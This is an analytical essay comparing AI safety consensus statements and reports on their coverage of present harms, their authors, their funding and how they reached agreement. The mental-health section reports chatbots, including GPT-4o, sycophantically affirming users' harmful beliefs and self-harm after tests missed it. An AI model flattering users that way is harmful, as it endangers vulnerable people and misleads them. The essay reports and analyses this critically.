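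Roytburg and Miller also measured how far apart the researchers are. Among authors with at least two papers in their collection, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. This divide is real, but some of their other figures make it look less severe. About 51% of these authors had published work with keywords from both fields. The two also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. But that share was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this dependence on a few people has little to do with the divide.

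They propose testing for both kinds of fault at once, for example by checking whether a model resists attempts to break its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. They also suggest using safety researchers' tools for looking inside models to audit them for bias. Both ideas seem practical, and a funder could support them without first deciding which danger is worse.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that AI safety was never mainly about extinction. They think presenting it that way drives off researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and creates resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the existential risk. To find out what safety researchers study, they searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, finishing on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. The search produced 2,666 papers, and they found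 another 117 by following citations from eleven influential ones. They kept 383 after screening.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that cause a system to make mistakes. The second largest was about the lack of ways to monitor systems, and the third was about systems whose purpose the designers had misunderstood or misstated. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers that directly discuss AI as an existential risk. They conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering work of making aircraft and medicines safe, and say they don't want to play down existential risk.

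Their method favoured this result. They left out online forums and most preprints, where people concerned about extinction publish much of their work. Their search terms included "robust", which was bound to bring in many papers about noisy data, but not "fair", "bias" or "discrimination". The review shows that safety research is broader than its reputation suggests, but most of the extra breadth is ordinary engineering, such as classifying blurry images, which has little to do with either human extinction or the harm done to the Dutch families.

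## How much each document says about present harms and ethics

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's findings depended partly on their search terms, and a comparison of the consensus documents could have the same problem. Readers could confirm their expectation of either neglect or breadth by choosing whether to look for "discrimination", which is absent, or "inclusion", which is present. Setting a scoring rule first and applying it to every text helps avoid this.

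### The method

The comparison covers nine subjects: discrimination, privacy, misinformation, labour and inequality, concentration of power, the environment, sexual deepfakes and child safety, mental health, and conflicting human values. A document scores 0 if the subject is absent, 1 if the authors mention it, 2 if they name it as something to research, and 3 if they give it its own section, policy heading or recommendation.

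The documents often use different words from these labels. A term for one form of a harm counts in full, so "market concentration" counts as concentration of power. A broader term such as "deepfakes" scores at most 1, because it could mean fake speeches by politicians rather than sexual images. Hopes for AI's benefits score 0, because wanting everyone to share in them is not the same as saying that AI makes inequality worse.

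Word counts are a useful check but can mislead. They need to exclude reference lists, which contain many titles about fairness and bias that may be cited for other reasons. "Bias" also has technical meanings, such as an adjustable number inside a model or a tilt in a measurement. The 2025 Singapore Consensus uses the word twice in its main text, both times technically. The 2026 main report uses it four times, once about society. "Environment" usually means the software in which an agent works, and "ecosystem" means the AI industry. The electronic text of the 2026 edition is missing some letter pairs, such as the "ff" in "effort", but none of the relevant words contains them.

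### One sentence, scored

In the 2025 edition, Song and colleagues say that field tests, which study AI's effects on real people, include work on "deepfakes, labour, inequality, market concentration, misinformation, polarisation, privacy, mental health, and education". Field tests are one of the edition's lines of research, so a harm on this list scores 2 if it is worded specifically enough.

Labour and inequality, concentration of power, misinformation, privacy and mental health therefore all score 2. Sexual deepfakes and child safety score only 1, because the word "deepfakes" is too general. That sentence adds nothing to the scores for discrimination, the environment and conflicting human values. The comparison has no rows for polarisation or education.

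The scoring method is generous, since a dozen words in one sentence produced five scores of 2. Most of these scores would be the same without that sentence, because mental health comes up again a few lines later and misinformation comes up in connection with labelling AI-generated content. The score for concentration of power would fall to 0, because the main text doesn't mention market concentration anywhere else.

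### The scores

The dialogues in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London share a column because their scores are identical. The Shanghai and London scores cover only what the signatories ask for, so a statement that scores 0 on a topic may still mention it in passing.

| Subject | Oxford 2023 | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai, London | Preprint 2023 | *Science* 2024 | Singapore 2025 | Singapore 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
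| Discrimination | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Misinformation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Labour and inequality | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Concentration of power | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Environment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sexual deepfakes and child safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Mental health | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Conflicting human values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

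Adding up the columns would make little sense, because a mention is not a third of a section. Several of the scores are also open to dispute:

- **Power, Oxford and Beijing (0).** The Oxford signatories warn, in the text from CHAI, that AI could "disempower existing institutions". The Beijing text from IDAIS has a red line on power seeking. The first is about institutions losing power and the second about AI systems gaining it, and neither is about companies or governments gaining too much.
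- **Inequality, Beijing (0).** The signatories want AI's benefits "shared broadly", which is a hope about benefits.
- **Conflicting values, Oxford (0).** The signatories want AI to follow "appropriate norms and values" but don't mention that people disagree about which ones are appropriate.
- **Environment, preprint and *Science* (0).** Both versions warn that uncontrolled AI could destroy much of the biosphere. That is an extreme risk, and the row is for harms such as the electricity and water that data centres use.
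- **Environment, Singapore (0).** Both editions mention ozone depletion, but only as a past case in which experts had to judge a risk early. In 2026, Casper and Mindermann also suggest using less capable systems for easy tasks, partly to save resources. They don't connect this with energy or emissions.
- **Privacy, Singapore (2).** Privacy is on the field-test list, but elsewhere it is mostly a limit on monitoring. The authors want to track how people use AI and acknowledge that this is hard to do without exposing private data.
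- **Misinformation, Singapore 2026 (2).** Labels for AI-generated content and better public understanding of AI would both help, but no section or recommendation is mainly about misinformation.
- **Labour, Singapore 2026 (2).** One policy heading is "AI agents in the economy", but the text under it is about making agents reliable enough for businesses to adopt. It doesn't discuss workers who might lose their jobs to them.

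A more generous scorer could raise some of these scores by a point, but the dialogue statements would still contain almost nothing on present harms, and the Singapore editions a good deal on some of them.

### The dialogue statements

The only score above 0 in the five dialogue statements is for misinformation. The Oxford signatories write that frontier systems "produce compelling misinformation" and present this as a near-term risk from malicious people who misuse AI. They recommend nothing specific about it.

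The IDAIS-Venice statement comes closest to discussing ethics. It asks states to help institute "ethical norms for AI engineering", under which engineers would have a personal duty to protect the public interest, similar to that of doctors or lawyers. An engineer with such a duty might well refuse to release a hiring tool that rejects qualified women. But the statement proposes the duty as part of a framework for preventing catastrophe and does not specify whether discrimination would breach it.

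The Oxford statement has only about 480 words, which explains its omissions reasonably well. Lack of space doesn't explain the omissions in the London statement, which is three times as long and includes details of DNA screening. The organisers chose a narrow subject because they thought rival states could agree on it. Critics who say that the dialogues neglect present harms are right about what the texts cover.

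Some of the dialogue scientists' demands could still help with present harms. The incident tracking and independent audits proposed in Oxford could allow a government to record a wrongful fraud accusation in the same register as a cyberattack, and auditors to test a model for discrimination while they had access to it. Whether they did so would depend on how the law defined "incident" and "safety", which is why critics care about these definitions.

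### What changed between the preprint and *Science*

The 2023 preprint makes the clearest case for addressing present harms of any of these documents written by safety researchers. It says that misinformation and discrimination by algorithms were already evident, and that dealing with ongoing harms and anticipating new ones was "not a question of either/or". It argues that the two kinds of risk often have similar mechanisms and solutions, and warns that AI in the hands of a few powerful actors could worsen global inequities.

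The version in *Science* leaves out the "either/or" passage and the warning about a few powerful actors. It still lists social injustice, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance among the large-scale dangers. Anyone comparing only these passages would conclude that the authors had become less interested in present harms.

The list of research problems changed in the other direction. Bias and the values of different populations appear only in the published list, under inclusive AI development. The figure for discrimination therefore rises from 1 to 2, and the figure for conflicting values rises from 0 to 2.

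Replacing an assurance that both kinds of harm matter with a place on the list probably helped researchers who study bias. They can cite the list in grant applications and may have a claim on the third of AI research budgets that the authors ask for. They aren't guaranteed a share, though, because a company could spend the whole sum on the other eight problems.

### What is new in the 2026 Singapore edition

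The Singapore editions differ in how they describe the purpose of risk assessment. In 2025, Song and colleagues wanted methods to study AI's "present impacts", which the 2026 edition changed to "present harmful impacts". The 2026 edition also added that research greatly under-emphasises the assessment of AI's effects on society.

Incidents were the main reason for the larger changes. Casper and Mindermann write that sexual deepfakes and "nudification", in which software turns a person's ordinary photograph into a fake nude, have greatly increased. They blame open models that made realistic video widely available and some commercial providers that lacked effective safeguards. Most closed models from reputable developers refuse such requests.

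They cite two figures. The first comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse. It estimates that photorealistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. The percentage is so large because the charity found only 13 such videos in 2024, compared with 3,440 in 2025. These are the videos its analysts came across, so the true totals are unknown. Better detection could explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it, because the increase is so large.

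The second figure is from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, which reports that 1.2 million children in 11 countries disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. That must be an estimate scaled up from surveys, since nobody has interviewed that many children, and children may not always know how an image was made. But it counts victims, so it is a more useful measure of how many people the problem affects than a count of videos.

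The guide for officials now has a separate heading for child safety and image-based abuse, which lists four kinds of work. Developers would share filters that remove abuse material from training data. Researchers would find reliable ways to remove the ability to "nudify" from models, so that modifying an open-weight model doesn't restore it. Companies would agree on standards for detecting and labelling AI images. Researchers would also measure how often the abuse happens and how it affects children, which applies the 2025 field test to a specific subject with some urgency.

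#### Mental health

Mental health has similarly gone from one item on a list to sharing a policy heading with consumer protection. Casper and Mindermann report that chatbots have been involved in suicides and other incidents among vulnerable people, and have sometimes supported users' harmful beliefs and plans.

They trace much of this to sycophancy, the flattery that chatbots can learn when developers reward them for users' approval. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect excessive sycophancy in its model GPT-4o, which then affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

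The best evidence that researchers could have noticed such problems earlier comes from a study of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues, whom Casper and Mindermann cite, found that discussion of attachment to the chatbot and emotional dependence on it rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press covered it. A developer monitoring the forum might have noticed the problem that much earlier. People who post about a chatbot aren't typical users, however, so the study is weaker evidence of how common dependence is.

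The 2026 edition is less careful about causes. It says in one place that chatbots were "involved in" suicides, and in another that sycophantic behaviour "has led to" psychosis and suicide. The second claim is much stronger. Someone who is becoming psychotic may also use a chatbot more, and individual cases can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway. The research it proposes would help settle the question, because it includes trials of mental-health effects that start small and expand gradually, as drug trials do.

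They also propose that companies monitor conversations for signs that a user may be vulnerable. The obvious drawback is that companies would have to infer people's mental health from some of the most private things they write. The authors sensibly ask for few false alarms, but they say little about what a company may do when it correctly identifies a vulnerable user.

#### People who do not use AI

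The 2026 edition mentions twice that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI and 3.7 billion do not use the internet. Almost everyone in the second group is presumably also in the first, so the figures shouldn't be added. Casper and Mindermann say that studying AI's global effects requires considering these people, and they acknowledge in their conclusion that much of the world has no part in the conversation.

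This is a real addition because AI systems can harm people who never use them. The families in the Dutch fraud case didn't use the tax authority's software, so a study of user conversations or a survey of user satisfaction would have missed them. But the authors mostly just acknowledge the problem, without proposing a specific study of non-users or a way to find people whom AI has harmed.

#### Discrimination, labour and the environment

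None of the seven policy headings in the 2026 edition names discrimination, labour or the environment. The subjects may still be covered, because the guide only organises research from the main report.

The main report discusses labour. It still lists the subject for field tests, and Casper and Mindermann cite work by Anthropic on how AI may be affecting the labour market. They also say that AI's effects on "education, labour, equality" and several other subjects are difficult to study and forecast, and they want research on what governments and companies can do to reduce the risks. They don't say which effects on workers matter most or how to study them.

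The main report does not mention AI's environmental impact. It mentions discrimination only in a warning about "pluralism washing", its term for using technical work on diverse values to avoid harder questions. According to the report, such work fails to address deeper problems of "systematic biases and social power dynamics" and can distract from them. This is close to Lazar and Nelson's view. But the warning comes at the end of a paragraph on how AI systems should handle disagreement between people, and no proposal for research on those deeper problems follows it.

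The organisers' scope partly explains this. Both editions focus on general-purpose AI, and the second explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Many of the best-known cases of discrimination involved narrow systems, including the Dutch risk profiles and the healthcare software that disadvantaged Black patients. The organisers could leave those cases to others and still consider them important.

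That explanation is incomplete, because companies can also use general-purpose models to screen job applicants. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot to rank CVs and it marks down people over fifty. The system is within the agenda's scope, and checking whether it treats older applicants worse is a technical task, so the organisers' decision to leave out policy research doesn't exclude it. A researcher could study this problem under field tests on inequality, but the agenda has no research item about it.

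### The two International AI Safety Reports

The International AI Safety Report is a useful comparison because it is much longer. The first full edition, published in January 2025, and the second both divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning those that come from the widespread use of AI across society. The table shows where each edition covers present harms.

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
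|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Own section, on bias | No section |
| Privacy | Own section | No section |
| Environment | Own section | No section |
| Market concentration | Own section | No section |
| Gap between countries in AI research | Own section | No section |
| Labour | Own section | Own section |
| Sexual deepfakes | Part of a section on fake content that harms individuals | Part of a section on AI-generated content and crime |
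| Manipulation | Own section, on public opinion | Own section, on influence more generally |
| Emotional dependence on AI | No section | Part of a section on human autonomy |

The first edition would have scored 3 on most rows of the earlier comparison. The second edition dropped five of the sections those rows cover and added one on how reliance on AI may weaken people's ability to think and choose for themselves. The new section covers AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or partners.

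In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl justify the narrower scope by saying they concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They note that governments at Bletchley singled out these risks while also recognising broader concerns such as human rights, fairness and privacy. They want their report to complement other assessments of those concerns, including the work of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI.

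Dividing the work among several assessments is reasonable, because a report that tries to cover everything may cover none of it well. But this depends on the other assessments having similar expertise and getting similar attention from governments. The word "emerging" also doesn't fully explain which topics the report kept. It still covers sexual deepfakes, which were a familiar problem by 2026. Yet it dropped its section on discrimination, even though new models can discriminate in new ways, for example when an AI agent handles a whole hiring process.

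Song and colleagues built the first Singapore Consensus partly on the broad 2025 report, which had whole sections on bias and the environment, but they left both subjects out of their agenda. This suggests that the gaps in the 2026 edition did not come from the narrower report, which the organisers drew on for their research proposals.

### Included as harms or as questions of justice?

The scores may show that scientists who first focused on catastrophe have gradually brought present harms into AI safety. Or they may show that these scientists have added only the harms that look like misuse or malfunction, and have left out questions of justice: who is harmed by errors, who profits, who may challenge a decision and who gets to make it.

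The 2026 edition sets research tasks on child sexual abuse and gives some data on its victims, which is the kind of evidence that would best support the first reading. It does the same for mental health, with weaker data. The documents have covered conflicting human values separately since 2025, when Song and colleagues called disagreement about how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and suggested drawing on methods such as voting. Both Singapore editions also call for research on how AI interacts with existing social, economic and political structures.

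If the second reading is right, the authors will describe harms by their technical cause, and the two new policy headings fit this well. Sexual deepfakes come from people misusing a model, and the remedies are filters and safeguards. Psychological harm comes from a model that flatters its users, which calls for better training and testing. A safety engineer can work on both with familiar tools and without taking a position on who should have power over whom.

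On sexual deepfakes, for example, Casper and Mindermann give a figure for children but don't discuss women, who are most of the adult victims. They also say little about what a victim can do once the image is public. Asking why most adult victims are women leads to questions about harassment, what the law offers them, and how quickly websites take the images down. Casper and Mindermann's remedies would reduce the number of images, which is probably the most important thing, but would do less for someone whose picture is already circulating at her school.

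Only a research item that starts from the people affected would count against the second reading. Such an item might compare a model's error rates for different groups, or test whether people who lose a job or a benefit because of an AI system manage to get the decision reversed. The item on inclusive development in the *Science* paper comes close, since it calls for ways to reduce bias. The 2026 Singapore edition uses the phrase "distributional AI safety" to mean keeping large networks of interacting AI agents safe, not to refer to the distribution of income.

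Casper and Mindermann acknowledge the gap in their conclusion. They write that better tools for managing risk do little to promote "fair distribution of benefits, or checks on power", and that robust policies have to complement these tools. They don't dismiss these questions, but they place them outside the research that the Consensus asks funders to support.

The first reading is right about sexual deepfakes and mental health, but the second better describes how the organisers chose those two harms. Both produced alarming incidents, and engineers can build partial remedies for both, as they can for discrimination. Tegan Maharaj, who sits on the 2026 steering committee, signed the 2025 letter on bias, as did people with specific ideas for technical tests. Adding one of those tests to the agenda would have been easy, and it seems unlikely that any company or government would have objected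 strongly enough to keep it out.

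## Who took part and who did not

The Singapore agenda contains no test for bias in hiring, possibly because the people most likely to ask for one did not take part. The published lists of names allow a partial check, since they show who signed or contributed and where each person worked. But an affiliation is poor evidence of what someone thinks. A researcher at OpenAI, for example, may worry more about discrimination than about pandemics.

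### How to count the names

The counts below include each person once per document, under the first organisation listed for them. Each person's country is where that organisation has its headquarters, or where its parent company does if it has one, so Google DeepMind counts as American although it is based in London. Research institutes, such as Bengio's Mila in Montreal, count as universities, and think tanks, campaign groups and industry bodies count as non-profits. Some placements rest on judgment, and a few could be wrong.

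IDAIS separately lists the signatories of each of the first four dialogues. The table leaves out the London dialogue because Tsinghua IIIS posted the signatories' names only as an image.

| Affiliation | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4 | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| United States | 8 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
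| Singapore | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Other European countries | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Intergovernmental, or none given | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 |

The lists from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) place the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield at Johns Hopkins University in every round, although IDAIS's own account of the Beijing meeting places her at the University of Toronto. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, is listed without an affiliation, which lowers the Chinese count by one in each of three rounds. Ya-Qin Zhang is missing from the Venice list, but FAR.AI's IDAIS page marks him as a signatory there. That page also adds Conor McGurk to Oxford and Beijing.

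The 106 signatures in the table come from 58 people. Thirty signed only once, and six signed all four times: Bengio, Yao, Russell, Hadfield, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum. Zhang would be the seventh if FAR.AI is right about who signed in Venice. Of the 58, 31 worked at universities or research institutes, 11 at non-profits, 7 at companies and 5 for governments or intergovernmental bodies, and 4 have no affiliation. Four of the 11 at non-profits worked for the Safe AI Forum.

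The Singapore lists are longer. The totals here include committee members, writers and secretariat as well as ordinary contributors.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 44 | 35 |
| Singapore | 21 | 32 |
| China | 15 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 12 | 6 |
| Canada | 8 | 4 |
| Other Europe, including EU bodies | 6 | 7 |
| Other Asia and Australia | 5 | 6 |
| Other international bodies, or unclear | 2 | 8 |
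| **Total** | **113** | **120** |
| Universities and research institutes | 47 | 35 |
| Non-profits | 26 | 42 |
| Governments and intergovernmental bodies | 21 | 20 |
| Companies | 19 | 23 |

The organisers report 11 countries in 2025 and 13 in 2026 but don't name them. The 2025 list shows affiliations in 10 countries, or 11 if Chile is included for Nayat Sanchez-Pi, whose entry mentions the Chilean branch of a French institute. The 2026 list shows 11, and the other two may be home to organisations whose base is unclear. Despite the number of countries, about seven in ten contributors to each edition had affiliations in the United States, Singapore or China.

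The sector figures are less reliable than the country figures. Song and colleagues list Dan Hendrycks under xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, while Casper and Mindermann list him under the Center for AI Safety a year later, so he is counted in a different sector even though his views may not have changed. But one change between the editions is too clear to be an accident of classification. The 2025 list included nobody from a Chinese AI company, while the 2026 list includes people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI, which makes it better evidence of what people inside the Chinese industry can accept.

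Participants mostly cannot be counted by discipline. The Singapore lists give employers but not departments, so a contributor from Tsinghua could be an engineer or a lawyer. The dialogue lists include job titles. Most are in computer science and AI, and a minority are in governance, law and international relations. None refers to sociology, medicine or employment.

### What repeated authorship does to agreement

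The four founders of the dialogues, Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang, took part in nearly all of these efforts. All four co-wrote the *Science* paper and are on the 2026 Singapore steering committee. Bengio, Russell and Zhang were also on the 2025 planning committee, but Yao does not appear anywhere on the 2025 list. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the other three are advisers to it.

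The overlap goes beyond the founders. Six of the eight planners on the 2025 Singapore committee and seven of the fourteen members of the 2026 committee had co-written the *Science* paper, based on a comparison with the author names given by the University of Oxford and by SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control*. Sören Mindermann, a lead writer in 2026, also co-wrote it. At least eight of the paper's twenty-five authors have signed a dialogue statement.

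The consensus documents share authors and sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached the same conclusions. Song and colleagues, for example, drew on both the *Science* paper and the International AI Safety Report.

The *Science* paper and the Singapore Consensus both call for better tests of dangerous capabilities, but they don't represent two independent groups reaching the same conclusion, so the number of documents is weaker evidence for it. This doesn't make the conclusion wrong, and the same scientists may recur because they are good at this work and willing to do it. The overlap also doesn't affect the agreement between Chinese and American signatories of any single text.

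Eight of the fourteen members of the 2026 steering committee had signed at least one of the first four dialogue statements, compared with nine of the other 106 people listed. Of the 120 people in total, 84 weren't in the 2025 edition. This is some evidence that the ideas have spread beyond the founders' circle, though the newcomers commented on an agenda that earlier participants had largely shaped. Their acceptance would be stronger evidence if they had independently written a similar agenda.

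### Attending, drafting and running the meeting

Not everyone who attended a meeting signed its statement. IDAIS names Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent attendees in Shanghai, but he isn't one of the 32 signatories. This could be for many reasons, including a rule at his laboratory, which co-hosted the event. According to Tsinghua IIIS, the London participants drafted and signed their statement during the three-day meeting. This gave every signatory a chance to change the wording, though not necessarily equal influence over it.

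The division of labour in Singapore in 2025 was more formal. The planning committee of eight, all from universities or Mila, prepared a consultation draft, and the other participants commented on it. Five people coordinated the writing: Max Tegmark, Mindermann, Stephen Casper and two officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital sector.

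In 2026, the committee grew to fourteen members. The six new members were Lee Wan Sie, one of the officials who had coordinated the writing; Yao; Zhou; Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore; Brian Tse of Concordia AI; and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies. None of them came from an organisation mainly concerned with fairness or rights.

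The bigger change was in who did the daily work. Ten of the twelve writing coordinators and secretariat members came from three organisations: five from IMDA, three from Concordia AI and two from the Future of Life Institute. Oskar Galeev, one of the three lead writers, was also from Concordia AI, while the other two, Casper and Mindermann, had university affiliations. The Future of Life Institute's involvement in the writing isn't entirely new, because Tegmark, its president and co-founder, is on the 2025 list, though only his university is given there.

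A secretariat can have a lot of influence, since it often handles invitations, deadlines and the circulation of drafts. The 2026 edition has more on sexual deepfakes and mental health than the 2025 one, and it appeared after organisations known for their work on catastrophic risk took on larger formal roles. This doesn't fit well with the suspicion that those organisations kept present harms out. Singapore's government, with ten IMDA staff in the 2026 list, had at least as much opportunity to influence the agenda, but it is unclear from the names whether it did so.

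### Hosts and money

Leaders of the organisations that co-host the dialogues with the Safe AI Forum often sign the statements. The founding chairman, chairman and director of the Beijing Academy of AI all signed the Beijing statement, and the president of the Berggruen Institute signed the Venice statement. Eight of the 32 signatories in Shanghai, including Yao, dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, worked for one of the three host organisations. Signature counts therefore include several people who attended because they organised the event.

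The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two grants for the dialogues, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. *Safe AI Forum operating expenses*, published by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the Forum's work on AI policy, under a programme on potential risks from advanced AI. There may be other donors. The International Dialogues on AI Safety page states that the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, which removes one conflict of interest, although company employees sign the statements.

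Funding helps explain the subject of the meetings. A funder with a programme on the risks of advanced AI will tend to support meetings about those risks, and the organisers then invite people who know about them. Funders and organisers therefore make much of the choice between present harms and extreme risks before drafting begins, and a statement can leave out AI ethics even if no participant is hostile to it.

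### Who was missing

Several people in the Singapore lists come from organisations that work on AI's social effects. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that involves the public in testing AI systems, contributed to both editions. The 2026 list includes Rebecca Finlay and Madhulika Srikumar of Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, and Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian group that studies technology and society. Mark Nitzberg is listed under both the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and Russell's centre at Berkeley. The lists don't show what any of them asked for or whether they got it.

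Fewer such people took part in the dialogues. Yi Zeng, who directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the first three statements. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, signed the Venice statement.

None of the six lists includes a trade union or an organisation of people harmed by AI systems. The 2026 Singapore edition has policy headings on child safety and mental health, but its list includes no child-protection charity, patients' group or medical body. Individual contributors may have relevant experience that isn't apparent from their employer's name. Still, a charity that removes child abuse images every day would have known things about the problem that few AI researchers do, and it would have been easy to invite one.

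The geographical gaps are just as large. The four dialogue lists include no affiliations in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The 2025 Singapore list has the Chilean connection but nobody from an identifiably African or South Asian organisation. In 2026, India had two contributors, Aneja and an official from its Ministry of Electronics and IT, and Robert Opp came from the United Nations Development Programme. None of that year's organisations is identifiably African or Latin American, though a few are hard to place. All the contributors took part as individuals, so the two from India did not speak for the country.

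### The case for a small table

The Safe AI Forum says its aim is "shared understanding and collaboration among key global actors", which is a reasonable purpose for a small meeting. A Chinese scientist and an American one who have met four times can admit to each other that a safeguard doesn't work, but might not do so in front of three hundred strangers. Some of the subject matter is also technical, and participants need to know a lot about how the systems work to judge whether the effects of a data filter will last through retraining, or whether a chip's past computations can be verified.

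These are good reasons to keep a meeting small, but they don't determine who should attend. If a group of thirty can speak candidly, a group of thirty that includes a union researcher and a Kenyan regulator probably can too, once its members have met a few times. Rules can also protect candour. A Brookings dialogue in July 2026 used the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it, and Brookings published an anonymised summary.

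Who is competent to answer also depends on the question. Engineers are the right people to ask whether a filter works, but they have no special knowledge of whether the next grant should go to research on deepfakes or on job losses. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests regional consultations, written submissions and explicit targets for balance, so that a forum reflects "not only those who build AI, but also those it governs".

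The argument for limiting who takes part is strongest for the dialogues, where participants try to work out how rival states could check each other's promises. It is much weaker for the Singapore Consensus, which lists 120 people. That group was already too large for the close discussion a small meeting allows, so adding a few more people would have done little harm.

### What a wider table chose

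The United Nations now has two bodies with much broader membership. Its scientific panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, so even this panel's leadership isn't independent of the earlier documents. According to Brookings, the panel's first report covers seven areas, including human rights, child safety, the economy and the environment. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

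That range is wider than Singapore's, but the membership may not be the only reason. The panel set out to assess AI as a whole, while the Singapore organisers limited themselves to technical safety research. The panel's forty members might have produced something much narrower under the same limit.

The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. That count is a better guide to who came than Brookings's description of all 193 member states sitting at the same table. The United Nations describes the Dialogue as open to all 193. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* asks for meaningful participation by historically underrepresented groups next time.

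The United States took part in Geneva only at working level, and it has also stepped back from the International AI Safety Report. It backed the first edition, but Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a blog post drawing on an article in *TIME*, quotes Bengio as saying that the US commented on earlier versions of the second edition and "declined to sign the final version". Fadumo Osman, a former tester of Anthropic's AI who wrote the post, treats the refusal as an attempt to avoid accountability, but also cites *TIME* as finding it unclear whether the US disliked the content or was withdrawing from international cooperation generally. Bengio called the decision largely symbolic. The experts controlled the text, so the refusal removed a government's endorsement but did not change the findings. It does fit a pattern, however, as neither Singapore list includes anyone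 from a US federal agency, while both include officials from Britain, Japan and South Korea.

The consultation before the Geneva meeting is the best evidence of what a wider group would prioritise. Organisations could pick up to four priorities from a list of themes. Most groups ranked safety first, and only governments put capacity-building first. IT-Online (2026) reports that transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did AI's social, economic and ethical implications.

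The ranking does not clearly show support for the scientists' position, because the option on the form was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which covers far more than catastrophe. IHRB, a human rights organisation, selected this theme in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* and called it "foundational". The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) objected in its submission to a "narrow focus" on AI safety at past summits, and asked for attention to harms that many countries, especially in the Global South, already experience. Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, wanted human accountability for AI and control over it to come first, with "no nonsense" about AI itself being an existential threat.

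The respondents also volunteered, so the results describe organisations with the time and interest to write to the United Nations. The results suggest that a Singapore conference with more civil society groups might still have called its subject safety, but given more of the agenda to rights and accountability. Including more governments from poorer countries would probably have changed the agenda more, because capacity-building, the theme that governments ranked first, isn't one of its four research areas.

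## Whether the documents measure agreement or rank priorities

People who answered the consultation before the Geneva meeting could pick at most four themes, so the organisers could report which themes ranked highest. The published accounts of how scientists agreed on the consensus documents do not mention a similar choice. The documents show that many experts accepted a text, but a funder who can afford only three projects also needs to know which ones experts consider most important.

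### How each group reached agreement

The dialogue participants write their statements in a few days. According to IDAIS, the Beijing statement came out of one day of technical and policy discussion. The Venice participants spent the first half of their meeting on their statement, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. IDAIS lists who signed each of the first four statements, but gives no ratings of individual demands or record of objections.

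A signature covers the whole text. A scientist who strongly favoured the Beijing statement's red line on weapons but found the one on power seeking much too vague might still have signed, because refusing would have withheld support from both.

Co-authors of a journal article normally approve the final manuscript, so each of the *Science* paper's twenty-five authors shares responsibility for all of it. They had about seven months between the preprint and publication to argue over the wording. But readers can't tell which of the nine research problems each author cared about most.

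The Singapore procedure was more elaborate. In 2025 the planning committee revised its draft over several rounds in response to participants' written and spoken comments. Song and colleagues say the result brings together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". The 2026 procedure was similar, except that the text updated the first edition and the steering committee received it for comment along with everyone else.

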